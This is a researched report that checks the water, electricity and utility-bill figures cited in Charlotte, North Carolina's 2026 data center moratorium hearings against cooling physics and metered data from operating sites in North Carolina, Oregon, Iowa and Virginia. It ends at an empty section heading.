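# Water, power and electricity bill figures in the May 2026 data center moratorium hearings, checked against measured data

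## The Charlotte hearings and the figures people cited

A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Most are small. An inventory of tax parcels in Charlotte, North Carolina, found about one million square feet of server rooms, IT closets and data centers, and most data centers in the state look like ordinary commercial buildings, according to WHQR's *Charlotte City Council to host public meeting on 150-day data center moratorium* (2026). (WHQR is a public radio station in Wilmington that carries reporting from WFAE, Charlotte's public radio station.) Hyperscale data centers, which companies build for cloud or AI computing, are far larger, and a single site usually draws tens to hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

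As proposals for hyperscale data centers spread, many local governments passed moratoriums, which temporarily stop them from accepting or approving applications for a type of development. In slides for a June 1, 2026 committee meeting, the City of Charlotte (2026) listed twelve other North Carolina cities, towns and counties that had passed one within the past year. Charlotte passed its own on June 8. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a policy research center in New York, counted 14 states where legislators had proposed a statewide moratorium. People on every side of Charlotte's debate cited water and power figures, most of which were for buildings that had not yet been completed.

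### From the May meeting to the October extension

In April, Mayor Vi Lyles broke a tie to keep a public hearing on data centers off the calendar, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council to finally debate data centers freeze* (2026). The council could not vote on a moratorium without a hearing.

The city council took the subject up again on May 11, when city staff presented what they knew about data centers and the projects on the way. Staff said a center being built near University Place could take up to 1.2 million gallons of water on a summer day, according to *Charlotte City Council weighs data center moratorium amid water, power concerns* (Turner, 2026), which compared that to the use of roughly 4,000 homes. Duke Energy, the region's electric utility, was invited but did not attend, according to Axios' *Charlotte City Council will vote on 150-day data center moratorium*. The council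 voted that night to hold a hearing on May 26.

About 50 people protested outside before the hearing and 36 signed up to speak, according to WHQR's *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing* (2026). Speakers against a pause had to talk over shouting and booing. On June 8 the council voted unanimously to stop taking applications for new data centers for 150 days, through November 5. Council member Victoria Watlington called the pause a chance to "align on the facts" before making policy, according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council approves 150-day data center moratorium* (2026).

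On October 12 the council heard from residents who wanted the moratorium extended and workers who wanted it lifted, according to Turner's *Ahead of data center vote, City Council hears from residents* (2026). On October 26 members voted unanimously to extend it. It will now end no later than October 18, 2027, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), about eleven and a half months after the previous end date. Members said they were waiting mainly on the state legislature, where a bipartisan proposal would impose a two-year moratorium statewide, according to WSOC-TV's *Charlotte City Council votes to extend pause on new data center developments* (2026). Some also passed on complaints from labor unions that the pause was causing them to lose work.

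### Three projects, one of which the city could stop

The 1.2 million gallon figure is for PowerHouse Charlotte, a campus that American Real Estate Partners (AREP) is building in the University City area of northeast Charlotte. On June 1, staff listed it at 1,250,100 square feet, with an expected capacity of 300 to 500 megawatts. Press reports and residents generally used the 300-megawatt figure. Axios described five two-story buildings totaling up to 1.5 million square feet, with the first due in April 2027.

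Digital Realty's campus on Moores Chapel Road, north of the airport, is larger. Staff put it at 400 megawatts, with 2.34 million square feet of data center space and 224,000 square feet of offices.

American Tower, a telecommunications company, wants to build a data center on Hood Road in east Charlotte, near the Reedy Creek Nature Preserve. It would cover up to 40,000 square feet and draw 3 megawatts, one hundredth of the lower figure for PowerHouse. Staff classed it as an "edge" data center, meaning a small site close to its users. The project still drew the most organized opposition, and protesters brought a petition with nearly 6,000 signatures to the May 26 hearing.

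American Tower's project is the only one of the three that the moratorium could delay. State law exempts projects that already have a building permit, a complete application or an approved site-specific plan, and the council had approved zoning plans for PowerHouse in 2023 and for Digital Realty in 2025. American Tower still needed a rezoning, so staff marked its project "paused", meaning it can resume when the moratorium ends. Sustain Charlotte, a local advocacy group, wrote in *Charlotte Needs Time to Get Data Center Policy Right* that all four projects in the city's pipeline would be exempt (the fourth is a 12-megawatt building uptown). The city's table contradicts that, as does council member Dimple Ajmera, who told the Charlotte Observer that the pause covers Hood Road, according to Ramsey's *Charlotte halts new data center construction, joining growing group in NC*.

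Staff exempted the PowerHouse project without qualification, while Axios' *City of Charlotte bans new data center construction for 150 days* mentions only its first phase as exempt. According to the staff table, the moratorium stopped 3 megawatts and let at least 712 megawatts go ahead.

### Who said what, and with which numbers

The hearing was on Tuesday, May 26, according to WHQR and WCCB Charlotte's *Charlotte Residents weigh in on proposed data center moratorium*, but WSOC-TV (2026) put it on a Monday night. WHQR reported that at least three people spoke against the moratorium. Bisnow's *Charlotte Locals Speak Out Against Data Centers As City Moves Toward Moratorium* cites the Charlotte Ledger, a local business newsletter, for a count of five out of 36 speakers who did not support it. Ledger reporter Ashley Fahey said in WFAE's *Speakers at public hearing mostly in favor of data center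 moratorium* (2026) that about five spoke "either neutrally or against". Three opponents and two neutral speakers would fit all of these counts.

Most of the testimony survives only as press quotations, but *Comments on the Charlotte Data Center Moratorium* (Drinkard, 2026) includes the full statement by Brandon Jones, the Catawba Riverkeeper. His nonprofit advocates for the river basin that supplies the region's drinking water.

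| Claim | Speaker, date and setting | Number? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerHouse could use as much as 1.2 million gallons of water a day in summer | City staff, May 11, council meeting | Yes | Turner |
| That is about the use of 4,000 homes | Reported alongside the staff figure, May 11; may be staff's comparison or the reporter's | Yes | Turner |
| A 300-megawatt data center would use enough energy for a city of 750,000 people | Unnamed resident, May 26, public hearing | Yes | WSOC-TV |
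| The Moores Chapel site would grow from 400 to 750 megawatts, up to 14 times Mooresville's residential demand | Apparently Craig Reynolds, resident, May 26, public hearing | Yes | WSOC-TV, Bisnow |
| Generating 400 megawatts takes 5.2 million gallons of water a day at the power plant | Brandon Jones, May 26, public hearing | Yes | Drinkard |
| A data center in Fayetteville, Georgia, used 30 million gallons without paying | Several speakers, May 26, public hearing | Yes | WHQR |
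| Diesel generator emissions | Residents, May 26, public hearing | No | WSOC-TV |
| Noise | Residents, May 26, public hearing | No | WSOC-TV |
| Heat | Antoinette Mingo, University City resident, May 26, public hearing | No | WHQR |
| Damage to groundwater | Nia Anderson, east Charlotte resident, May 26, public hearing | No | WHQR |
| Higher utility bills | Hood Road petition, by May 8; residents, May 26, public hearing | No | Axios, WFAE |
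| Lower costs over time than without the growth | Duke Energy, statement to the press, by May 8 | No | Axios |
| Significant tax revenue for the city | Larry Shaheen, real estate lawyer, May 26, public hearing | No | Bisnow |

Every number in the table concerns water or electricity. In these accounts, no speaker gave a figure for diesel exhaust, noise, temperature or household bills.

The resident who spoke of a city of 750,000 people also gave a floor area of 2.5 million square feet, which does not fit the 300 megawatts cited. That power figure matches PowerHouse, which staff listed at 1.25 million square feet. The speaker, or WSOC-TV's summary, may have combined PowerHouse's power with Digital Realty's total floor area of 2,564,000 square feet. Or someone may have counted a two-story building twice, since 2.5 million is almost exactly double the PowerHouse figure. Either way, 1.25 million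 is the better number for PowerHouse. The 750,000 may be related to a May 8 Axios report that one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, could power about 750,000 homes, though that figure assumes more than three times as much power and counts homes rather than people.

The comparison for Mooresville, a town north of Charlotte, is at least internally consistent. WSOC-TV did not name the speaker, but Bisnow quoted Craig Reynolds, a business executive, saying that a data center can command "eight to 14 times the combined residential power" of a city. Dividing 400 megawatts by eight gives 50, and dividing 750 by 14 gives about 54, so both ends of the range imply similar residential demand. The 750-megawatt figure is less well supported, because staff's table lists 400 megawatts for the site and no later expansion.

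Jones's figure of 5.2 million gallons a day estimates the water a power plant would use to generate 400 megawatts, not the water a data center would take from the city's pipes. Jones scaled it down from the nearby Catawba Nuclear Station, which uses about 30 million gallons a day to produce 2,300 megawatts, and the arithmetic is correct. The result isn't comparable with the staff's 1.2 million, which is for cooling water on site. Jones also acknowledged how little was known, noting that the region's main water plan leaves out growth from data centers for lack of reliable information.

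No one cited a figure for how data centers affect bills. Council member LaWana Mayfield asked on May 11 what data centers cost residents. Reynolds wanted tax revenue from the sites returned to residents as dividends to offset their electricity and water bills. Duke told Axios that growth would mean "lower costs than customers would otherwise face", a claim that can't be checked directly against actual bills because it depends on what customers would have paid without the growth. Duke also said that data centers made up less than 1 percent of its peak demand and could reach about 10 percent of its electricity sales by 2030.

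### The case against a pause

Collin Brown, a land-use lawyer, told the council on May 26 that data centers were becoming critical infrastructure, "just like utilities and roads". Bobbi Jo Lazarus, speaking for real estate developers, said Charlotte could not step backward on the infrastructure behind modern business and education, but added that residents' questions deserved answers. Shaheen made the tax argument and also argued that the council had no authority to halt a project already under construction or to change certain zoning classifications. The legal argument was sound for the big campuses. The city attorney told the council much the same on June 8, and a 2024 state law bars local governments from reducing what owners may build unless the owners consent.

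The city staff's summary of the hearing includes another objection, that some of the claims people were repeating might be true of hyperscale sites but not of every data center. The Hood Road petition, for example, warned that American Tower's 3-megawatt project "would use massive amounts of electricity and water".

Bruce Thompson, a lawyer at Parker Poe, had warned before the hearing that a moratorium could make an industry feel unwelcome. Thompson cited North Carolina's 2017 pause on wind energy, saying developers then looked to other states. Thompson also said data centers often become a county's largest property taxpayer, and WHQR reported that Google had done so in Caldwell County and Apple in Catawba County. But in the reports of the hearing, no opponent of the moratorium said how much PowerHouse or Digital Realty would pay Charlotte.

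### The same claims in Lysander, New York

Lysander, a town near Syracuse, had a similar debate that month over a developer's proposal for a 300-megawatt data center on 120 acres. On May 7 the town board voted 4–0 for a six-month moratorium, to November 7, after residents raised concerns about noise, energy demand, utilities and traffic. The minutes published by the Town of Lysander (2026) record no figures, perhaps because the supervisor had asked people to address the moratorium and not the merits of data centers. Citizens Against Lysander Data Center did give figures in its petition, *Moratorium Preventing Data Center in Lysander, NY*. It equated 300 megawatts with 200,000 homes, put cooling water at 1 million to over 5 million gallons a day and noise at often over 80 decibels, and warned of diesel generators and of grid costs passed on to residents. These concerns were nearly the same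 as those in Charlotte, but the figures differed. In Charlotte, 300 megawatts was equated with a city of 750,000 people. Lysander's planning board members had already agreed on April 27 that public information on data centers "may be inconsistent", according to the Town of Lysander's *Planning Board Meeting* (2026).

### Units, and three kinds of figure

A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, equal to one million watts. A megawatt-hour is the energy that a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. The two units are related in the same way as gallons per minute and gallons. If PowerHouse drew its full 300 megawatts around the clock, it would use 7,200 megawatt-hours in a day and about 2.6 million in a year. At half that draw it would use half as much energy, but people would still call it a 300-megawatt campus. A claim that 300 megawatts equals a city's energy use therefore requires an assumption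 about the site's average draw, and the resident on May 26, as quoted, did not give one.

Figures also differ in whether they are forecasts, permit limits or meter readings. A forecast is an estimate, made before a site runs, of what it will use. The 1.2 million gallons is a forecast for summer, so multiplying it by 365 would not give a year's water use. A permit limit is a legal maximum. For example, data centers in Charlotte need an air quality permit from Mecklenburg County, but a site can emit much less than its permit allows. A meter reading records what a site used.

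PowerHouse cannot have an operating record until its first building opens, which AREP expects in April 2027, and residents may not see the readings even then. On May 26, Jones asked for data centers to report their actual water and energy use once they are running. In August, staff were still evaluating a requirement for ongoing water reports, according to the City of Charlotte's *Data Centers Update* (2026).

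## What the 1.2 million gallons a day figure measures

The figure staff gave the council for PowerHouse on May 11 is a forecast of peak-day demand, the most water that planners expect a site to take on its heaviest day, usually in summer. It is unclear who calculated it or what they based it on. The City of Charlotte's June 1 slides recap the May 11 meeting and list each project's floor area and megawatts, but not its water use. The August slides set out the city's options on water but also omit the figure.

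The 1.2 million gallons a day figure may well have come from Charlotte Water, the city-owned utility. The City of Charlotte already does a water impact study for every large user, and such a study would need a peak-day figure to show whether pipes and pumps were big enough. If so, the developer or its engineers probably supplied the number when they asked for service, and it would be a request for capacity, which can be more than a site ends up using. The water might not be for cooling. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of what data centers demand from public water systems, describes a Wisconsin developer who asked a town for the same amount. Early reports said that water was for cooling, and later ones said it was for fire suppression.

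### How much of the campus it covers

Turner's report of the May 11 meeting refers to "one data center", but PowerHouse is a campus of five buildings. When Town Lane and PowerHouse Data Centers (2024) announced their purchase of the land, they described 2.5 million square feet and 300 megawatts, with potential for more. The City of Charlotte's *Rezoning Petition 2023-030* (2023) allows the same floor area. The resident who cited 2.5 million square feet on May 26 was therefore probably repeating the developer's number rather than combining two projects or double-counting. The staff table lists 1,250,100 square feet, half of what the zoning allows, so it may cover only a first phase or only the ground area of two-story buildings.

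If staff's figure of 1.2 million gallons a day covers only half of the campus, the whole campus could use 2.4 million. The full campus is the more natural reading, because the same row of the table gives 300 to 500 megawatts, the power for the entire site, but the city's slides don't confirm this.

The developer also described the buildings as shells, which tenants usually fit out themselves, and was advertising them to cloud and hyperscale companies. A tenant could still change the cooling design, and therefore the water use.

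### How the number changed in retelling

Axios' *What even is a data center?* cites the city's presentation but says that the site "uses 1.2 million gallons of water per day". It omits the words "could", "as much as" and "summer", which all appear in Turner's report. The first building is not due until spring 2027, so the site had no servers to cool at the time.

PowerHouse would probably use far less than the 438 million gallons a year that the Axios sentence implies if taken literally. Han and colleagues found that a data center's water use on its heaviest day often reaches six times its daily average and sometimes exceeds ten times. At a ratio of six, PowerHouse would average 200,000 gallons a day, or 73 million a year. At ten, it would average 120,000 a day, or 44 million a year. The site's actual ratio depends on its cooling design, which the developer hasn't published, so neither figure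 is a forecast.

The comparison with 4,000 homes implies 300 gallons per home per day. Charlotte Water's *2025 Annual Report* bases its average customer bill on 7 Ccf a month. One Ccf is 100 cubic feet, or 748 gallons, so that customer uses about 172 gallons a day. At that rate, 1.2 million gallons a day would supply nearly 7,000 homes, so the comparison with 4,000 makes PowerHouse look smaller than a comparison based on the utility's figure would.

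Someone might have picked 300 gallons a day per home because homes also use more water in summer, when people water their lawns, and a data center's peak day is best compared with a hot day at a house. Household averages also vary by place. NCEJN (2026), an environmental justice network that campaigned against a data center near Raleigh, used about 250 gallons a day for a home in Wake County, which would make 1.2 million gallons equal to the daily use of 4,800 homes. Dividing all the water Charlotte Water pumps by its 337,614 connections gives 369 gallons a day, but that average includes businesses. So 4,000 homes is at the low end of a reasonable range for a summer day. Over a whole year, a site averaging 200,000 gallons a day would use only as much water as about 1,200 homes at the utility's average.

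The citywide comparison is wrong. Axios wrote that all of Charlotte Water's customers use a total of 11 million gallons a day, but the utility reported pumping an average of 124.55 million gallons of drinking water a day in fiscal 2025, over eleven times as much. At 300 gallons a day per home, Axios's figure would cover about 37,000 homes, in a system that serves more than a million people. PowerHouse's peak is about 1 percent of the city's average use, while Axios's figure would make it 11 percent.

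The source of the 11 million figure is unclear. Charlotte Water's *Reclaimed Water System* (2026), a slide deck, puts average drinking water flow at 118 million gallons a day, so someone may have dropped a digit. The figure could also be the rounded average flow at the Mallard Creek wastewater plant, which serves the University City area. The slides put that flow at 10.7 million gallons a day.

### How a data center gets rid of heat

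Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, which the building removes in two stages. In the first, which Han and colleagues call server-level cooling, fans blow air past the chips or pumps push liquid through plates attached to them, and the air or liquid carries the heat to a heat exchanger elsewhere in the building. This stage consumes no water because the same liquid keeps circulating. AI servers often need liquid cooling because they produce so much heat in so little space, but air still removes 20 percent or more of the heat from a liquid-cooled rack.

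The second stage moves the heat outdoors, and this is where buildings differ.

With evaporative cooling, warm water from the heat exchanger typically goes to a cooling tower, where it trickles down through moving air. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest before it returns to the building. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators drain some of it and top up the tower. In *Data Centers in the Charlotte Region*, an industry guide, REBIC (2026) says older systems cycle water two to five times before it evaporates or is drained.

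Dry cooling evaporates no water. Fans blow outdoor air across coils that hold the warm liquid, much like the radiator in a car. But air cannot cool a liquid below the air's own temperature, so on a hot day the building may have to run chillers, large refrigeration machines that use a lot of electricity. Evaporation can cool the liquid further, because a wet surface gets cooler than the air around it unless the air is already saturated.

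"Air cooling" can mean blowing air past the servers or using dry coils outside, and a building can do one without the other. "Closed-loop" is more confusing. REBIC uses it for a system that the builder fills once and that releases its heat to outdoor air without evaporation. But the term can also describe a system in which liquid circulates in a closed loop inside the building while a tower outside evaporates water all summer. A developer could therefore truthfully promise closed-loop cooling for the servers and still need a million gallons a day.

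Some speakers on May 26 asked the council to require closed-loop systems, according to WHQR (2026). According to the city's August slides, the building code prevents the city from requiring a specific cooling system. Senate Bill 730, a state proposal, would require closed-loop water cooling, but the water savings would depend on whether the law covered the outdoor stage of cooling.

REBIC argues that the debate about water is "becoming obsolete for new construction" because companies are moving to designs that evaporate no water. But the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District's *Data Centers Community Considerations* (2026) advises communities to expect evaporative cooling in a developer's initial site plan. The University of Georgia's *How Data Centers Impact Surface and Ground Waters* reports that the vast majority of large data centers with water-based cooling use open evaporative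 systems, because these work well and save energy. The forecast of 1.2 million gallons a day for PowerHouse is hard to reconcile with a zero-water design, unless the water is for something other than cooling.

### Why demand peaks in summer, and what it costs to avoid it

A data center's servers can produce about as much heat in January as in July. In cool weather outdoor air can remove that heat, so some sites evaporate water on only a limited number of days a year. At those sites, most of a year's water use can fall within a few hot weeks, when residents are also watering lawns and reservoirs may be low.

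An operator can avoid this peak by using dry cooling, but dry cooling uses more electricity. According to the city's August slides, designs that use less water tend to use more energy. Han and colleagues quote an estimate for one technology company's planned campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling would use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than dry cooling during the grid's summer peak. If the same percentages held in Charlotte, a campus that drew 300 megawatts with evaporative cooling on the hottest afternoons would draw about 400 to 460 megawatts with dry cooling. The estimate is for one company in a hotter climate, so the increase in Charlotte could be smaller. Still, a developer with only 300 megawatts secured would have to take any extra power for cooling away from the servers.

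With dry cooling, some of the water saved at the site may instead evaporate at a power plant. Generating electricity for servers takes much more water than cooling them, according to *Experts say powering data centers uses more water than cooling them* (Hager, 2026), a report from Arizona.

### Checking the figure against the heat

At a constant 300 megawatts, PowerHouse would use 7.2 million kilowatt-hours a day. The 1.2 million gallons is about 4.5 million liters, which works out to 0.63 liters per kilowatt-hour.

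Operators call this ratio water usage effectiveness, or WUE. They normally report it for a whole year, dividing the water used by the energy the computers use, excluding cooling and lighting. The developer described its 300 megawatts as "critical power", which usually means power for the computers, so the 0.63 figure probably uses the standard divisor. If the 300 megawatts were for the whole site, the computers would use less than 7.2 million kilowatt-hours a day and the ratio would be somewhat higher.

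REBIC says the target for leading designs is 0.30 liters or lower. PowerHouse's 0.63 is more than double that, but it is for the worst day of the year. If that day's ratio were six times the average for the year, the average would be about 0.1.

The campus's heat output provides another check. Running at 300 megawatts for 24 hours would produce about 26 trillion joules of heat. Evaporating one liter of water at ordinary outdoor temperatures absorbs about 2.45 million joules, so removing all the heat by evaporation would take about 10.6 million liters, or 2.8 million gallons. This assumes that the campus runs at full power all day, that all its electricity becomes heat, that the cooling equipment adds no heat, and that no heat escapes by warming the air.

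Staff's figure is 43 percent of that, even if every gallon evaporates. But a tower sends some water to the sewer, and Han and colleagues estimate that data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they take. The table shows how the result changes with the campus's power draw.

| Average draw that day | Liters per kWh at 1.2 million gallons | Gallons needed to evaporate all the heat | Share of heat removed if all 1.2 million gallons evaporate | Share if 75 percent evaporates |
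|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MW | 1.26 | 1.4 million | 86% | 64% |
| 300 MW | 0.63 | 2.8 million | 43% | 32% |
| 500 MW | 0.38 | 4.7 million | 26% | 19% |

At half power, 1.2 million gallons a day could remove most of the campus's heat through evaporation. At 300 megawatts, the campus would need another method for more than half of the heat, perhaps dry coolers running alongside the towers. Both scenarios are plausible, so the staff figure is physically reasonable and does not appear exaggerated. Running at full power and cooling entirely by evaporation would take more than twice as much water, or about 3.7 million gallons a day if a quarter of the intake went to the sewer.

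Planned water use varies widely with cooling design. PowerHouse's forecast works out to 4,000 gallons a day per megawatt. WFAE's *Data centers use a lot of water* (2026) reports that the developer of a proposed 900-megawatt data center in Edgecombe County, in eastern North Carolina, expects it to use about 500,000 gallons a day. That is about 560 gallons a day per megawatt, one seventh of PowerHouse's rate. The Edgecombe figure may be an average rather than a peak, which would explain part of the gap.

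### Water taken and water lost

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes, and consumption is the part that evaporates instead of returning to the sewer or river. Staff's figure of 1.2 million gallons a day appears to be withdrawal, since a utility has to deliver every gallon whether or not it comes back.

A proposed project in Apex, near Raleigh, shows how much withdrawal and consumption can differ. Its developers wanted to build a 300-megawatt data center, the same size as PowerHouse, but dropped the plan in March 2026. According to WFAE, it would have used up to 1 million gallons a day, a third of which would have evaporated. At that maximum, it would have withdrawn 1 million gallons a day and consumed about 333,000, with the rest returning through the sewer to the treatment plant. Opponents and developers could both have quoted correct but different figures for its water use, depending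 on whether they meant withdrawal or consumption.

The one-third share that evaporates at Apex is unusually low. Han and colleagues estimate 75 percent nationally, and the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District, citing a 2024 Google report, puts the loss from evaporative cooling at about 80 percent. Of the 1.2 million gallons PowerHouse would use on its peak day, 400,000 would evaporate at the Apex share and 960,000 at the Georgia share. No published plan gives PowerHouse's share, so the effect of the same 1.2 million gallons on the river could vary by more than a factor of two.

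The Apex developers would have used reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater for uses other than drinking. Jonathan Jacobs, the town's water resources director, told WFAE that Apex had been "very firm on no domestic water" for the project. That would have protected the drinking water supply, but reclaimed water that evaporates in a cooling tower doesn't return to the river, and Jacobs pointed out that Fayetteville and Harnett County, downstream, depend on the wastewater that Apex returns there.

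### Whether PowerHouse would use reclaimed water

If PowerHouse used reclaimed water, a comparison with homes would be misleading, because the campus would take little of the drinking water that homes use. Some signs suggest it may use reclaimed water, but this hasn't been confirmed. Govly's *Data Centers Task Force Meeting* (2026), an unsigned summary of a city meeting on August 19, mentions that Charlotte Water discussed reclaimed water for cooling "in some data centers" but doesn't name any.

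Charlotte Water's own slides, which are better evidence, list "Data Center" as a potential new user of reclaimed water from the Mallard Creek plant. The slides don't name PowerHouse either, but it is the obvious candidate because it's the hyperscale campus under construction in that part of the city. The word "potential" suggests that nobody had signed a contract.

Charlotte Water shut the system down in 2014 after someone illegally discharged PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, into the wastewater. It restored service in fall 2024, and the 2025 annual report names a golf course as the only customer. The golf course used 14.5 million gallons that year, or about 40,000 a day. UNC Charlotte, the next customer, has a 30-year agreement for what appears to be 53 million gallons a year, or about 145,000 a day, for irrigation and for cooling campus buildings. PowerHouse's use on a peak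 day would be more than six times those two daily averages combined.

The plant could probably supply that much. Its permit allows 4 million gallons of reclaimed water a day, and 1.2 million is 30 percent of that. The utility is also planning an expansion, which the slides list as a three-year, 8-million-gallon-a-day project. But the slides also list pumping and the differences between supplying irrigation and supplying cooling towers as challenges.

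Charlotte has another reason to want large users on reclaimed water. The city pumps its drinking water from the Catawba River basin, and its state certificate lets it transfer no more than 33 million gallons a day to the neighboring Rocky River basin. According to the slides, reclaimed water offsets demand for drinking water. But as in Apex, evaporation would leave less water for those downstream. If all 1.2 million gallons evaporated, the loss would be about 11 percent of the Mallard Creek plant's average flow.

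### Why one hot day can matter more than the year

Water utilities have to build treatment plants, pumps and pipes that can meet demand on the heaviest day, such as during a heat wave, even if much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the year. A data center that takes 1.2 million gallons a day on only a few summer days therefore needs as much capacity as a factory that takes that amount every day, although the factory might use six or ten times as much water over a year.

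Han and colleagues estimated what this means for the whole country. They took water use from the 2024 sustainability reports of five hyperscale companies and seven colocation companies, which rent out data center space. Companies rarely disclose their peak use, so the researchers estimated the ratio of peak day to average day from government records, utility data and planning documents, choosing what they considered conservative values. They then projected demand to 2030 under low and high growth in computing, with water use per unit of computing energy staying the same, falling 5 percent a year or falling 10 percent a year.

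If their efficiency does not improve, data centers are projected to withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons of water in 2030. That is 0.6 to 1.1 percent of all withdrawals by US public water systems. Their share of consumption is higher, at 4 to 7 percent, because data centers evaporate about 75 percent of their water, while other users evaporate about 12 percent.

The capacity needed is much larger than those annual totals suggest. From 2024 to 2030, data centers would need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity, while New York City's entire supply averages about 1,000 million. The new capacity would be more than three times the industry's projected average withdrawals in 2030, which are 220 to 410 million gallons a day, including data centers that already existed in 2024. If water use per unit of energy fell by 10 percent a year, the new capacity needed would drop to between 227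 and 604 million gallons a day. The researchers value the new capacity at roughly $10 billion, and at up to $58 billion with high growth and no efficiency gains.

The weakest part of the estimate is the data on colocation. The colocation companies in the sample account for only 22 percent of their sector's computing load, compared with about 86 percent for the hyperscale companies, and colocation uses about 48 percent of all data center electricity in the US. The peak ratios also come from whatever records happened to be public. But the argument about capacity doesn't depend on the exact totals, and individual cases support it. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center asked for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's surplus, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". A data center in Indiana may be unable to run at full capacity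 until 2031, when its allocation of 8 million gallons a day becomes available.

Charlotte's three drinking water plants can treat 174 million gallons a day and average 118 million, so PowerHouse's peak demand would use about 0.7 percent of capacity. The Wisconsin town that received the same request had much less spare capacity, under 2 million gallons a day, and the upgrades cost the developer over $100 million. If Digital Realty's 400-megawatt campus used water at PowerHouse's rate per megawatt, the two together would need 2.8 million gallons a day, under 2 percent of Charlotte's capacity. Charlotte has less spare capacity in summer than these averages imply, and the citywide figures don't establish whether the mains near University City are large enough.

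Han and colleagues recommend that data centers report their peak water use as well as their annual total. Readers would learn little about the staff forecast from an annual total for PowerHouse, because 73 million gallons in a year could mean 200,000 gallons every day, or far less on most days and 1.2 million on the hottest.

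## What water meters at operating data centers show

Meta's 30-megawatt data center in Forest City, in western North Carolina, used about 4.2 million gallons of water in 2024, WFAE reported, or about 11,500 gallons a day. At the same rate, a site the size of PowerHouse, which is ten times as large, would use about 115,000 gallons a day. That is less than a tenth of the 1.2-million-gallon figure that Charlotte's staff gave the council.

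The 115,000 gallons a day is an annual average and the staff figure of 1.2 million is a summer peak, so the difference doesn't show that staff exaggerated. Han and colleagues cite data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, whose water use on the heaviest day of 2024 reached ten times their average. If Forest City had the same ratio, a 300-megawatt version of it would use 1.15 million gallons on its heaviest day, close to the staff figure. With a ratio of six, it would use 690,000.

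The cooling designs may also differ. WFAE did not report Forest City's, and PowerHouse's developer hasn't published one. The Meta site also may not have drawn its full 30 megawatts. If it averaged 15, its water use per megawatt would be twice as high, and the scaled figure would be 230,000 gallons a day.

### Google's sites

Google's data center in Lenoir, also in western North Carolina, consumed 327 million gallons of water in 2024, or about 893,000 gallons a day, according to company figures cited by WSOC-TV. That is 78 times Forest City's total. If the figure measures consumption rather than withdrawal, and the usual 75 percent of the water withdrawn evaporated, the site withdrew about 1.2 million gallons on an average day, as much as staff forecast for PowerHouse's heaviest day.

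The longest public record is from The Dalles, an Oregon city of about 16,200 people where Google opened its first local data center in 2006. Google's sites there used 104 million gallons in 2012 and 434.4 million in 2024, according to city records cited in Daily Tidings' *Google Data Centers Used 40% of The Dalles' Water in Oregon*. They used nearly 550 million in 2025, according to OregonLive's *More Oregon water for Google's data centers, more concern over secrecy* (2026). That averages 1.5 million gallons a day, nearly 40 percent of the city's water. Google's share was 12 percent in 2012, according to Ehrlich's *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026).

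Google used 355 million gallons of water in The Dalles in 2021, or 29 percent of the city's water, according to city records cited in WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. Google put its consumption that year at almost 275 million gallons. That is 77 percent of the city's figure, close to the share of water that data centers typically evaporate, so the city probably counted withdrawal and Google counted consumption. The city's figure is the better comparison for the PowerHouse forecast, which also appears to be for withdrawal.

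Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used more water in 2021 than any of the company's other US sites. It withdrew 1.1 billion gallons, or about 3 million a day, according to Trellis, a sustainability news site. The average Google data center consumed 450,000 gallons a day that year.

Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reported that the company's water use has grown since then and reached a record in 2025. According to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026), its conservation projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons, or 78 percent of its freshwater consumption, which implies that it consumed about 9.9 billion. Those projects may help rivers, but they don't reduce the amount of water that a town's pumps and pipes must deliver to the data center.

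Google reports its water totals without giving each site's capacity in megawatts, so the totals can't show how much water a campus of PowerHouse's size would need. The best evidence on that comes from Virginia.

### Northern Virginia's utility records

Northern Virginia and nearby Maryland have the world's largest concentration of data centers. *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026), a fact sheet from the Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB), covers more than 290 buildings with a total power demand of about 5,400 megawatts. The commission took average and peak water use from the utilities Loudoun Water and Prince William Water and matched it to power capacity estimated from the data centers' air permits.

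Individual sites averaged between 100 and 1,600 gallons a day per megawatt, depending on how they were cooled. Sites with evaporative cooling used up to 8,500 at peak. The commission's average for the whole basin is 800, though the average calculated from its other numbers is closer to 1,000. It estimates that data centers in the Washington area evaporate about 4 million gallons a day. If that is 75 percent of what they withdraw, they withdraw 5.3 million gallons a day, or nearly 1,000 for each of the basin's 5,400 megawatts.

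These averages are low partly because about 40 percent of the facilities rely only on air cooling. Many others evaporate water in summer and use cold outdoor air in winter.

Loudoun Water's data center customers used 10.9 million gallons on their heaviest day in 2024, or 2,716 gallons per megawatt of computing load, according to Han and colleagues. That total includes reclaimed water, which many tallies omit. Loudoun Water sold data centers an average of 2.46 million gallons of drinking water a day in 2023, according to utility reports excerpted in Green Risks' *Loudoun Water* (2025). It also delivered 736 million gallons of reclaimed water to them in 2024, about 2 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Dateline Ashburn*. Although the drinking water and reclaimed water figures come from different years, counting only drinking water would miss nearly half of what the data centers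 used.

Data centers in Prince William County use less water in total, but their use peaks more sharply. Prince William Water reports that data center buildings there used an average of 13,600 gallons a day each in 2023, with a maximum of 102,000. (The maximum could be one building's highest daily use or the daily average for the building that used the most.) Data centers accounted for 1.4 percent of the system's average demand in 2023 but 6 percent of its maximum demand, according to slides on the county's water supply (Prince William County, 2024).

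### Water use per megawatt

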